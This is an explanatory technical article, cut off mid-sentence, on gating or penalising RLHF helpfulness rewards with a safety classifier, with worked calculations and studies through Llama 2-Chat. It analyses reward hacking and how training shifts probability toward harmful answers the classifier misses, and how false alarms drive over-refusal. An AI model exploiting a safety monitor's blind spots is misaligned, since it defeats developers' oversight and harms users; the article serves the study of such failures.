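# Gating the reward with a safety classifier in reinforcement learning of language models

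## How a safety classifier's verdict enters the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training on text. Developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. The reward model's score for how well an answer serves the user is called the helpfulness reward. The language model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible answers to any prompt.

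An answer can earn a high helpfulness reward and still be unsafe, as with clear and complete instructions for building a weapon. Developers therefore often add a safety classifier, a separate model that scores answers for harmfulness, and combine the two scores into the single reward that reinforcement learning needs. Some use a gate, which removes the helpfulness reward from any answer the classifier flags as harmful, however large that reward was. Others keep the helpfulness reward and subtract a penalty for harm.

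### One training step

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard training loop. In each step, the policy samples one or more answers to each prompt in a batch from a fixed dataset. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm updates the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Because the score usually applies to the whole answer, a gate usually does too, so a long reply with one dangerous paragraph loses the reward for all of it.

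The reward is not the only term in the calculation. Developers start from a model that already writes fluently, and they charge the policy for moving away from it. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $r$ for the reward and $\pi$ for the policy, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

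Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. Training code can estimate the divergence from sampled answers by subtracting each answer's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the policy. If an answer is 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, its penalty is $\beta \ln 100$, or about $4.6\beta$. Increasing $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model but limits how far it can change to increase reward. The penalty applies whether or not the classifier flags an answer, so a gate that sets an answer's reward to zero does not by itself push that answer's probability to zero.

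The main reason for the penalty is reward hacking, which occurs when training raises the computed reward while the quality that developers wanted it to measure gets worse. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) restates the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which a computed reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders.

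In a typical run, according to Lambert, quality first rises with the reward, then declines as the reward keeps climbing. The policy may have learned to write long, confident answers that score well without being helpful. A KL penalty limits how far this goes but doesn't fix the reward model's faults, as *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) points out in arguing for additional judges. A safety classifier is also a learned measure and has its own faults.

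### How PPO and GRPO use the score

A raw reward of 0.6 means little unless we know the policy's usual reward on that prompt. Both common algorithms therefore use an advantage, which is how much better or worse an answer scored than expected. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its expected reward from a value function, an additional network that predicts the remaining reward at each token (a word or piece of a word). PPO also limits the size of each update. For each token, it divides the probability under the updated policy by the probability under the policy that produced the answer. Once this ratio leaves a set range in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update.

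The value function is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without it. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ answers, the reward model scores them, and each answer's advantage is its standing within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

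When the whole answer gets one reward, every token in it receives the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of updates but puts the KL penalty in the training objective, whereas PPO normally subtracts it from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers and a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.04. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety judges, used groups of 8 and a main $\beta$ setting of 0.001.

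Suppose four answers to one prompt earn helpfulness rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.21, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If a safety classifier flags the 0.9 answer and a gate sets its reward to zero, the mean drops to 0.375 and the advantages become −1.51, +0.90, +0.90 and −0.30. Training now suppresses the formerly best answer most strongly and makes the two 0.6 answers, which had no effect before, more probable. If the classifier flags all four answers, all four rewards are zero and the group provides no signal for improving the policy.

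### What a safety classifier outputs

Some classifiers return only a label, while others return a score or a probability. Many are language models, so developers can compute a score from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *ThinkSafe* (2026) divides the probability of "safe" by the sum of the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", which gives a score between 0 and 1. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) instead takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and does so separately for ten kinds of harm, such as self-harm and help with crime.

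A threshold turns the classifier's harm score into a flag. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier flags an answer that scores 0.85 and passes one that scores 0.75. It can err by passing a harmful answer (missed harm) or by flagging a harmless one (a false alarm). Recall is the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful.

*SafeRI* (2026) gives figures for a real classifier, though it intervenes while a model is writing and isn't used in a reward. At a threshold of 0.8, it had a precision of 0.885 and a recall of 0.920 on paired safe and unsafe beginnings of answers to the same prompts. For 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, those rates give the following counts.

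| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 92 | 8 (missed harm) | 100 |
| Harmless answers | 12 (false alarms) | 88 | 100 |

Recall is 92 out of 100 and precision 92 out of 104, but precision depends on how common harm is. If only 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the error rates stay the same, the classifier catches 46 harmful answers, misses 4 and wrongly flags 114 harmless ones, so precision falls to 29 per cent. The share of harmful answers shifts during reinforcement learning as the policy changes, so precision measured before a run may not hold halfway through it. Recall can also shift if the policy begins to produce kinds of harm that were rare in the test set.

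Raising the threshold on a harm score causes fewer false alarms but more missed harm, and lowering it does the opposite. Under a gate, a false alarm removes the reward from a good answer, while a harmful answer that the classifier misses keeps its helpfulness reward. The harmful answers a classifier misses are its blind spot.

Some systems set a threshold on confidence instead. Lee and colleagues studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability $p$ that an answer is harmful, and defined its confidence as the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Jev's verdict is final if its confidence is at least 0.93; otherwise, a stronger judge can take over. The blind spot of such a judge is the harmful answers it confidently passes, since no second judge checks them. On a test set with human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and confidently flagged no harmless ones. Raising the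 threshold to 0.99 would have cut the confident misses from 11.2 to 1.9 per cent of the harmful responses, but would have sent 63 per cent of all responses to the stronger judge.

### Five rules for one answer

Let $h$ be an answer's helpfulness reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and $s$ its safety score, from 0 for clearly harmful to 1 for clearly safe. Let $c$ be the harm verdict, 1 if the classifier flags the answer and 0 if it does not. The table applies five rules to a harmful but useful answer ($h=0.9$, $s=0.2$, $c=1$) and to a polite refusal ($h=0.3$, $s=1$, $c=0$). Rules with a fixed penalty weight $\lambda$ use $\lambda=0.5$.

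| Rule | Reward | Harmful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate to zero | $h$ if $c=0$; 0 if $c=1$ | 0 | 0.3 |
| Override by the safety score | $h$ if $c=0$; $s$ if $c=1$ | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Soft gate | $h \cdot s$ | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Additive penalty | $h - \lambda c$, with $\lambda$ fixed | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Constraint | $h - \lambda c$, with $\lambda$ adjusted during training | $0.9 - \lambda$ | 0.3 |

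In one method from Xu and colleagues at Meta, the hard gate sets an answer's reward to zero if it fails any judge and otherwise leaves the reward unchanged. Zero works as a punishment only if it is the lowest possible reward. Raw scores from a reward model have no fixed range, and a dull but harmless answer may well score below zero. Xu and colleagues convert each raw score into an estimated probability that the answer beats a baseline answer to the same prompt, which keeps every reward between 0 and 1. Developers can also give unsafe answers a fixed score below zero. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, an unsafe answer gets −1.0, a safe one +1.25, and a safe and friendly one +2.50.

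An override is a hard gate that gives flagged answers a substitute score instead of a fixed one, so a borderline answer still earns more than an appalling one. Meta used a version of it for Llama 2-Chat in 2023. A soft gate varies the reward gradually with the safety score. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses a safety score of 1 for full compliance with policy, 0 for a severe violation, and something in between for borderline cases. An answer with a safety score of 0 receives zero reward, however helpful it is.

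With an additive penalty, $\lambda$ acts as a price for harm. Developers fix the price in advance, and $c$ may be a graded cost instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Under a constraint they fix a limit on average harm and let the price follow. After each batch the training code compares the measured average $\bar{c}$ with the limit $d$ and updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\bar{c} - d)\big),$$

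where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays under. Optimisation theory calls this $\lambda$ a dual variable. Xu and colleagues built their methods to do without one because of the tuning that it requires.

The additive row of the table shows why a veto was attractive. The harmful answer earns 0.4 after its penalty and the refusal earns 0.3, so training favours the harmful answer. A higher $\lambda$ would reverse the order here, but if helpfulness scores have no upper limit, some answer can be helpful enough to outweigh any fixed penalty. Xu and colleagues criticise weighted averages for the same reason. They argue that a mix of 90 per cent helpfulness and 10 per cent harmlessness may suit ordinary requests and still produce risky answers to dangerous ones. With those weights, an answer with $h=0.9$ and a safety score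 of zero earns 0.81, while the refusal in the table earns 0.37.

In an experiment outside safety training, one reward crowded out another when the two were added. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one reward for correctness and another for brevity. When they added the two, the model ended up giving bare guesses about nine tokens long. It solved 22 per cent of held-out problems within four attempts, against 63 per cent after training on correctness alone. When they gated the brevity reward, giving it only for correct answers, the model solved 58 per cent. Brevity had crowded out correctness because it was much easier to achieve. In safety training it is less obvious which reward is easier, since a model can get a full safety score simply by refusing.

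### Judging the answer or sorting the prompt

Developers can also keep helpfulness and safety apart through prompt routing, which chooses the reward by the type of prompt before the policy responds. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), a moderation classifier rewards answers to harmful prompts, and a general reward model rewards answers to harmless or ambiguous ones. The study found that this split gave a better balance between safety and refusal than a single preference reward for all prompts. The training also multiplies either reward by a format score of 0 or 1, which acts as a gate but checks the layout of the model's reasoning rather than safety.

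Under this kind of routing, answers to harmful prompts receive no helpfulness reward, so a classifier has none to take away. But the routing can miss a harmful answer to a harmless prompt. For example, asking which cleaning products are dangerous to mix is harmless, but an answer that turned into a recipe for toxic gas would go to the general reward model with no safety check. A gate on the answer would send the same text to the safety classifier regardless of the prompt.

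Xu and colleagues first sort prompts into tasks, each with its own reward model and judges, and then gate the answers within each task. Their safety judge covers prompts with harmful intent, while the judges for general chat check for factual errors and for refusals of requests the model should have answered.

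## A gate and a penalty compared on one prompt

A reward rule sets the reward for each answer, but the trained policy's chance of giving that answer also depends on the other answers it could give, because their probabilities must add up to 1. When a gate makes some harmful answers less likely, the probability moves to the answers the classifier passes, including the harmful ones it misses. If there are only a few possible answers, a short formula gives the end point of training, so we can compare a gate with a penalty using only a calculator.

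### The formula for the trained policy

Take a single prompt. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the reference model's probability of answer $y$, and let $R(y)$ be the final reward, after any gate or penalty. Training with a KL penalty looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

subject to their sum being 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, here $\mu$, for the condition on the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

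$$R(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0,$$

and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}.$$

Each answer's probability under the reference model is multiplied by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$. Dividing these products by their total, $Z$, makes them add up to 1.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reaches the same result by rewriting the objective as $\beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no other policy does as well. The argument holds for any reward function, including one that drops when a score crosses a classifier's threshold. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula for $\pi^*$ to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in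 the 2000s, and notes that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the total $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\;e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}.$$

The odds between two answers therefore depend on their starting odds and the difference between their rewards, and on nothing else.

### One borderline prompt

Suppose a user asks how burglars get past a common type of door lock. The model may refuse, give safe help by explaining the lock's weaknesses and recommending a better one, or give full instructions for a break-in. The classifier flags most of the break-in instructions but passes those that read like a locksmith's training notes. It also mistakenly flags a little of the safe help. The example is hypothetical, and its shares and scores are made up.

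| Kind of answer | Starting share | Helpfulness $h$ | Reward under a gate to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 30% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Safe help, passed | 36% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Safe help, flagged | 4% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Harmful help, caught | 24% | 0.9 | 0 |
| Harmful help, missed | 6% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The classifier flags 80 per cent of the harmful answers and 10 per cent of the safe help. Harmful help has the highest helpfulness reward because the reward model scores complete instructions higher. The calculation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum for this prompt and that the classifier is fixed and deterministic. It does not include the effects of training on other prompts.

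With $\beta=0.5$, the starting share of refusals is multiplied by $e^{0.2/0.5}=1.49$, that of safe help that passes the classifier by 3.32, and that of harmful help that the classifier misses by 6.05. Flagged answers have zero reward, so their multiplier is 1. The five products are 0.448, 1.195, 0.040, 0.240 and 0.363, which add up to 2.286. Dividing each by this total gives the trained policy. The same steps with other rewards and a smaller $\beta$ give the rest of the table.

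| Share of answers (%) | Start | No gate, $\beta=0.5$ | Gate, $\beta=0.5$ | No gate, $\beta=0.1$ | Gate, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 30 | 12.5 | 19.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Safe help, passed | 36 | 33.3 | 52.3 | 5.6 | 22.9 |
| Safe help, flagged | 4 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.6 | under 0.1 |
| Harmful help, caught | 24 | 40.4 | 10.5 | 75.0 | under 0.1 |
| Harmful help, missed | 6 | 10.1 | 15.9 | 18.7 | 76.7 |
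| All harmful help | 30 | 50.5 | 26.4 | 93.7 | 76.7 |

At both settings, the gate leads to fewer harmful answers than training on helpfulness alone. With $\beta=0.5$, the share of harmful answers also falls slightly below its starting level, from 30 to 26 per cent, but harmful answers that the classifier misses grow from 6 to 16 per cent of all answers. With $\beta=0.1$, 77 per cent of the policy's answers are harmful, and the classifier misses almost all of these, so a developer who looked only at its flags would see a nearly perfect result.

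### Why missed harm grows

Before training, there is one missed harmful answer for every six passed safe ones. The harmful answer's reward is 0.3 higher, so with $\beta=0.1$ training multiplies the odds in its favour by $e^{3}$, about 20, giving 3.3 missed harmful answers for every safe one. The gate doesn't affect these odds because it changes neither reward. It only divides the probability that the flagged answers lose among the passed answers, in proportion to the shares they would have without the gate. With $\beta=0.5$, this makes the share of every kind of passed answer, whether a refusal, safe help or missed harm, 1.57 times as large as it would be without the gate.

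This calculation holds even if the policy does not represent the classifier or try to evade it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same optimum as a Bayesian update, in which the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. In this interpretation, the answers the classifier misses gain probability because the starting model already gave them some and the reward favours them.

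The flagged answers also keep their starting proportions, with caught harm outnumbering flagged safe help by six to one both before and after training. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) proves that, in general, the optimum preserves the reference distribution among answers with equal reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the KL divergence into one part for the balance between good and bad answers and further parts for changes within each group. A change within the flagged group would therefore increase the KL penalty without increasing the reward.

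These results depend heavily on the assumption that the classifier always misses the same answers. If its mistakes were random instead, every harmful answer would have a 20 per cent chance of passing each time the policy wrote it, and every piece of safe help would have a 10 per cent chance of being flagged. Harmful help would then earn 0.18 on average, less than a refusal, while safe help would earn 0.54. With $\beta=0.1$, 2 per cent of the trained policy's answers would be harmful instead of 77 per cent, although the classifier's recall on the starting model is 80 per cent in both cases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the automatic graders used for reinforcement learning, also explains that a policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. For a yes-or-no reward with random errors, the review finds that the learning signal is multiplied by 1 minus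 the sum of the two error rates, or 0.7 with the rates here, so learning slows down but keeps its direction.

A gate does not always increase missed harm. An answer gains probability if its multiplier exceeds $Z$, that is, if its reward exceeds $\beta \ln Z$. In the gated case with $\beta=0.5$, that threshold is 0.41. If the reward model scored harmful help at 0.3 instead of 0.9, missed harm would fall from 6 to 5.4 per cent of answers. Total harm would fall faster, from 30 to 17 per cent, so missed harm's share of the total would rise from 20 to 31 per cent. Lee and colleagues call this pattern concentration, and use escape only for a rise in the amount of missed harm, as in the original example. Which one occurs depends on how highly the reward model scores the missed answers for usefulness, which the classifier's error rates don't measure.

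### How strongly β matters

A smaller $\beta$ gives differences in reward more weight. At 0.04, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, the formula gives 99.7 per cent missed harm on the example prompt. Some recipes omit the KL penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools, does so to encourage exploration. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this tendency comes from maximising expected reward, and that a KL term only counteracts it and needs careful tuning.

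Some experiments support the effect of $\beta$. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) observed reward hacking in GRPO mainly when $\beta$ was small. The model gave minimal answers, sometimes without any reasoning, that still earned a positive reward. *Safety Instincts* (2025) varied $\beta$ in safety training that rewarded confident answers and used no classifier. The smallest value, 0.0001, produced the highest safety score, 99.7 per cent, but results fell by 5.6 points on a reasoning test and 3.7 points on a coding test, which the paper describes as possible overfitting to refusals. At 0.005 the safety score was 98.3 per cent and general ability was highest. A weak penalty lets probability move to whatever the reward ranks highest, which was refusals for that model and is missed harm in the lock example.

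Real runs stop before they reach the optimum, so the figures for small $\beta$ are limits rather than forecasts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models against automatic checkers that wrongly accept some answers. In two of its task families, the share of wrongly accepted answers stayed flat even when training ran twice as long. An earlier theory had predicted that such answers would die out, and the study does not resolve the disagreement. A flat share would be consistent with the odds formula, because a checker that rewards all accepted answers equally gives the wrong ones no advantage over the right ones. A gate on a helpfulness reward is more vulnerable to such errors, because a harmful answer that the gate misses can earn a higher reward than a safe one.

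### Setting a price on harm

With an additive penalty of $\lambda=0.5$, a harmful answer that the classifier catches on the lock prompt earns 0.4, twice the reward for a refusal. The refusal earns more only when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.7, although 0.3 is enough to put the caught harmful answer below a safe, helpful answer that passes the classifier. The next table gives the trained policy for several values of $\lambda$, with $\beta=0.5$ throughout.

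| Share of answers (%) | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0.7$ | $\lambda=0.9$ | $\lambda=2$ | Gate to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 17.3 | 18.7 | 19.7 | 22.0 | 19.6 |
| Safe help, passed | 46.2 | 49.9 | 52.7 | 58.7 | 52.3 |
| Safe help, flagged | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Harmful help, caught | 20.6 | 14.9 | 10.6 | 1.3 | 10.5 |
| Harmful help, missed | 14.0 | 15.1 | 16.0 | 17.8 | 15.9 |
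| All harmful help | 34.7 | 30.1 | 26.6 | 19.1 | 26.4 |

A penalty of 0.5 leaves more harm than there was before training. A penalty of 0.9 cancels the whole helpfulness reward of caught harm, and the result is almost the same as the gate's. A penalty of 2 is harsher than the gate and leaves less harm, because it pushes the reward for flagged answers well below zero. The gate's advantage is that the developer doesn't need to know how high the helpfulness reward of a harmful answer can go. None of these rules reduces the harm that the classifier misses, which rises with the penalty towards a limit of 18 per cent. With $\beta=0.1$, the gate and the 0.5 penalty both leave 77 per cent harm, nearly all of it missed by the classifier.

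A penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward of every flagged answer, which preserves their ranking by helpfulness, while a gate gives them all the same reward. With $\lambda=0.5$, caught harmful answers get a reward of 0.4 and wrongly flagged safe answers get 0.1. Training with $\beta=0.5$ then raises the ratio of their probabilities from 6 to almost 11, whereas under the gate it stays at 6. Preserving the ranking is bad here because the harmful answers rank higher. On a prompt where most flagged answers were false alarms, the ranking would be useful, and a gate would discard it. Multiplying helpfulness by a graded safety score, as in OpenAI's safe-completions, is one way to keep a ranking that also reflects the degree of harm.

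Choosing $\lambda$ is harder when helpfulness scores vary between prompts and models. In experiments on correctness and brevity, Li and colleagues found that lowering the weight of the easier reward delayed the collapse of correctness but did not prevent it. A weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. A gate removes the incentive at any weight, which they prove for a simplified model with three possible actions.

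*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses a method between a gate and a penalty. It passes each reward through a function that flattens out at high values, then adds the results. Further gains in helpfulness therefore add less and less to the total, while a falling safety score can lower it without limit. The sum behaves roughly like a logical "and", which is high only if both rewards are adequate. Policies trained this way had more balanced scores on the two rewards than policies trained on a plain sum, which often scored far higher on one reward than the other.

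### Moving the threshold

A developer can lower the classifier's threshold so that it misses less harm, but it will then raise more false alarms. The next table adds two invented settings to the original one. All three use the gate, and refusals again start at 30 per cent.

| Threshold | Missed harm at start | Flagged safe help at start | All harm, $\beta=0.5$ | Missed harm, $\beta=0.5$ | Refusals, $\beta=0.5$ | Missed harm, $\beta=0.1$ |
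|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12% | 1% | 34.1% | 27.3% | 16.8% | 85.9% |
| Middle | 6% | 4% | 26.4% | 15.9% | 19.6% | 76.7% |
| Low | 3% | 12% | 23.2% | 9.3% | 23.0% | 67.8% |

At the high threshold, harm rises above its starting level despite the gate, even with $\beta=0.5$. At that $\beta$, moving from the middle threshold to the low one halves the share of harmful answers the classifier misses and cuts missed harm after training by about two fifths. With $\beta=0.1$ the same change helps much less, because training can amplify even a few missed answers. To keep missed harm to 10 per cent of answers with $\beta=0.1$ and everything else as in the middle row, the classifier could miss only about one harmful answer in 150, compared with one in five in the example.

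Frequent false alarms can cause over-refusal. Suppose the classifier flags every substantive answer about locks, safe or harmful, so that only a refusal keeps its reward. The probability of a refusal rises from 30 per cent to 39 per cent with $\beta=0.5$ and to 76 per cent with $\beta=0.1$, while the probability of safe help falls from 40 per cent to 35 and 14 per cent respectively. This happens even though the gate does not raise the reward for refusing.

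If the classifier flags all the safe help but still misses the same 6 per cent of harmful answers, the result is much worse. With $\beta=0.1$, the missed harmful answers make up 99.4 per cent of the model's output, because the false alarms have removed safe help as the main alternative. False alarms can therefore make a model more dangerous as well as less useful if they occur on a topic where the classifier also misses harmful answers.

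A fixed penalty $\lambda$ cannot keep wrongly flagged safe responses above a refusal and also put flagged harmful responses below one. The first requires $\lambda$ to be below 0.4 and the second requires it to be above 0.7, but the classifier gives both the same flag, so both receive the same penalty.

### Where zero lies on the reward scale

A gate to zero works in the example because every passed answer earns more than zero. Raw reward-model scores are not guaranteed to be above zero, and developers can centre them by subtracting the average, which stabilises training according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) centred its reward models so that the starting policy averaged zero, which made the models comparable with one another. Without a gate, centring does not affect the optimum, because a constant added to every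 reward cancels out of the odds. With a gate, it does, because the flagged answers keep a fixed reward while the scores of all the others shift.

The average helpfulness of the starting answers in the example is 0.57. After centring, a refusal scores −0.37, safe help +0.03 and harmful help +0.33. A gate that sets flagged answers to zero now scores caught harm just below safe help and well above a refusal. With $\beta=0.5$, harm ends at 39 per cent instead of 26. If the reward model's scores were all lower by 1, every passed answer would score below zero, so flagged answers would get the highest reward. Harm would then reach 52 per cent, slightly more than with no gate.

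Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, met this problem when they trained image generators. Their reward model learned from about 5 million human votes between pairs of images, and optimising it led to garbled lettering that nobody had asked for and to photographic realism in prompts that called for another style. They added detectors for both faults. For every image they first standardise the preference score over the batch, so that zero is the batch average, and then apply

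$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0),$$

where $z$ is the standardised score and $v$ is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The veto cancels a positive score and leaves a negative one alone. An ordinary gate to zero on this scale would raise a faulty image from below average to average, whereas the one-sided veto never raises any score. It also pays nothing for passing the detectors, so the model can't collect reward merely by satisfying them.

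They compared the veto with adding the detectors' approval as a further reward. Under one preference model, an AI judge preferred the trained generator's images to the original model's 63 per cent of the time with the veto and 53 per cent with the addition. Under a second preference model, the figures were 57 and 42 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run, at the best of five checkpoints. A run with no detectors scored 64 and 58 per cent, so the veto did better than the addition but did not improve the preference rate over training without detectors.

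The lock example shows a limitation of the one-sided veto for safety training. Standardised over the starting answers, a refusal scores −1.36 and a caught harmful answer scores +1.21. The veto lowers the harmful answer's score to zero, which is still above the refusal's. Because the veto removes the benefit of a harmful answer but does not penalise it, a refusal can score higher only if another part of the reward supports it.

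### What a group of eight answers teaches

The calculations so far describe an end point, but GRPO, which works from small groups of sampled answers, approaches a slightly different one. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO also scales each starting probability by a factor that grows with the answer's expected advantage, but the factor is not the exponential of the reward. The percentages in the tables would therefore change under GRPO. The paper also concludes that with $\beta$ at 0.04, the default of a widely used training library at the time, the result may mostly reflect the reward.

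Suppose the policy samples eight answers to the lock prompt and the classifier flags seven, which get reward 0. The eighth is a refusal with reward 0.2. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation 0.066, so the refusal's advantage is 2.65 and each flagged answer's is −0.38. If the eighth answer is instead harmful help that the classifier missed, with reward 0.9, the mean and standard deviation are both 4.5 times as large, so the advantage is still 2.65. Any positive reward among seven zeros gives an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the convention for the standard deviation affects such estimates, and dividing by seven instead of eight gives 2.47. Under either convention, if all the other answers are flagged, a harmful answer that the classifier misses is reinforced as strongly as a correct refusal would be.

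*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the same weakness in automatic checks of program code and puzzles. These checks are nearly always right when they reject an answer but often wrong when they accept one, and training directly reinforces every wrong answer they accept. The paper proposes learning only from the rejections. A safety classifier that rarely flags safe responses but misses many unsafe ones has a similar weakness.

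When a group contains six flagged answers, a refusal and a harmful answer that the classifier missed, the refusal has an advantage of +0.21 and the missed harmful answer +2.58. Both passed the gate, but the harmful answer is reinforced more strongly because its helpfulness reward is higher. Penalties have a threshold effect in small groups. With only two answers, GRPO gives +1 to the better and −1 to the worse, however close their rewards are. If one is a refusal and the other a harmful answer that the classifier caught, a penalty of 0.69 leaves the harmful answer with the higher reward, so the model is trained exactly as it would be with no penalty. A penalty of 0.71 gives the refusal the higher reward and reverses the direction of training.

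If the classifier flags all eight answers, a gate leaves no reward signal, and only the KL term acts on the policy, pulling it back towards the reference model. A penalty subtracts the same $\lambda$ from all eight rewards, which doesn't change the advantages because GRPO ignores a constant shift. The differences between the original rewards still produce a signal, but on this prompt it is misleading. If seven of the answers are harmful and one is safe help, the safe one gets an advantage of −2.65.

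A gate leaves more groups without a signal when the policy starts out producing more flagged answers. If 28 per cent of its answers are flagged, as in the original example, a group of eight will very rarely be flagged in full. At 95 per cent, two thirds of groups will be, so the policy learns least from the gate on the prompts where it most reliably produces harmful answers. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for reasoning models, filters out prompts on which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. Applied to a safety gate, the same filter would drop a prompt on which every sampled answer was harmful.

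Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model never succeeded at the task. He recommends logging the share of groups whose answers all get the same score, and starting with tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds. A high share isn't always a problem, since another of his models learned steadily even though 70 per cent of its training steps had zero reward. With a safety gate, an unflagged answer counts as a success, and a model that already refuses some harmful requests before reinforcement learning will sometimes produce one.

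## Llama 2-Chat: the safety score replaces the helpfulness score

Meta used an early form of safety gate to train Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models released in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the reward rule, its threshold and the error rates of the classifier it relies on. The rule combines a check on each answer with a sorting of the prompts, which later systems often use separately.

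### Two reward models

Meta's annotators wrote prompts and compared pairs of answers from different versions of the model, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and chose the safer answer. Because the two aims can conflict, Touvron and colleagues expected a single reward model to have difficulty scoring both well, so they trained one for each. Each model scores an answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

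Two examples in the Llama 2 paper show how far the helpfulness and safety scores can diverge. One model, asked how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up, gave a step-by-step account that scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to explain how to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

On new comparisons, the accuracy of the safety and helpfulness models differed more on helpfulness than on safety. The safety model agreed with the annotators on 64.5 per cent of the safety pairs, and the helpfulness model on 62.8 per cent. On the helpfulness pairs, the safety model agreed with them 56.2 per cent of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the safety score alone is a poor guide to how useful an answer is.

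Training on comparisons also makes a fixed cut-off harder to set. It teaches a model the difference between two answers' scores, and adding the same amount to both leaves that difference unchanged but can move them across the cut-off. Meta's annotators therefore also recorded whether each answer in a safety pair was safe, and an extra training term taught the safety model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. At a cut-off of 0.5, this raised the share of unsafe answers the model caught from 73.0 to 90.4 per cent.

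### The reward rule

With $s$ for the safety score and $h$ for the helpfulness score, the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

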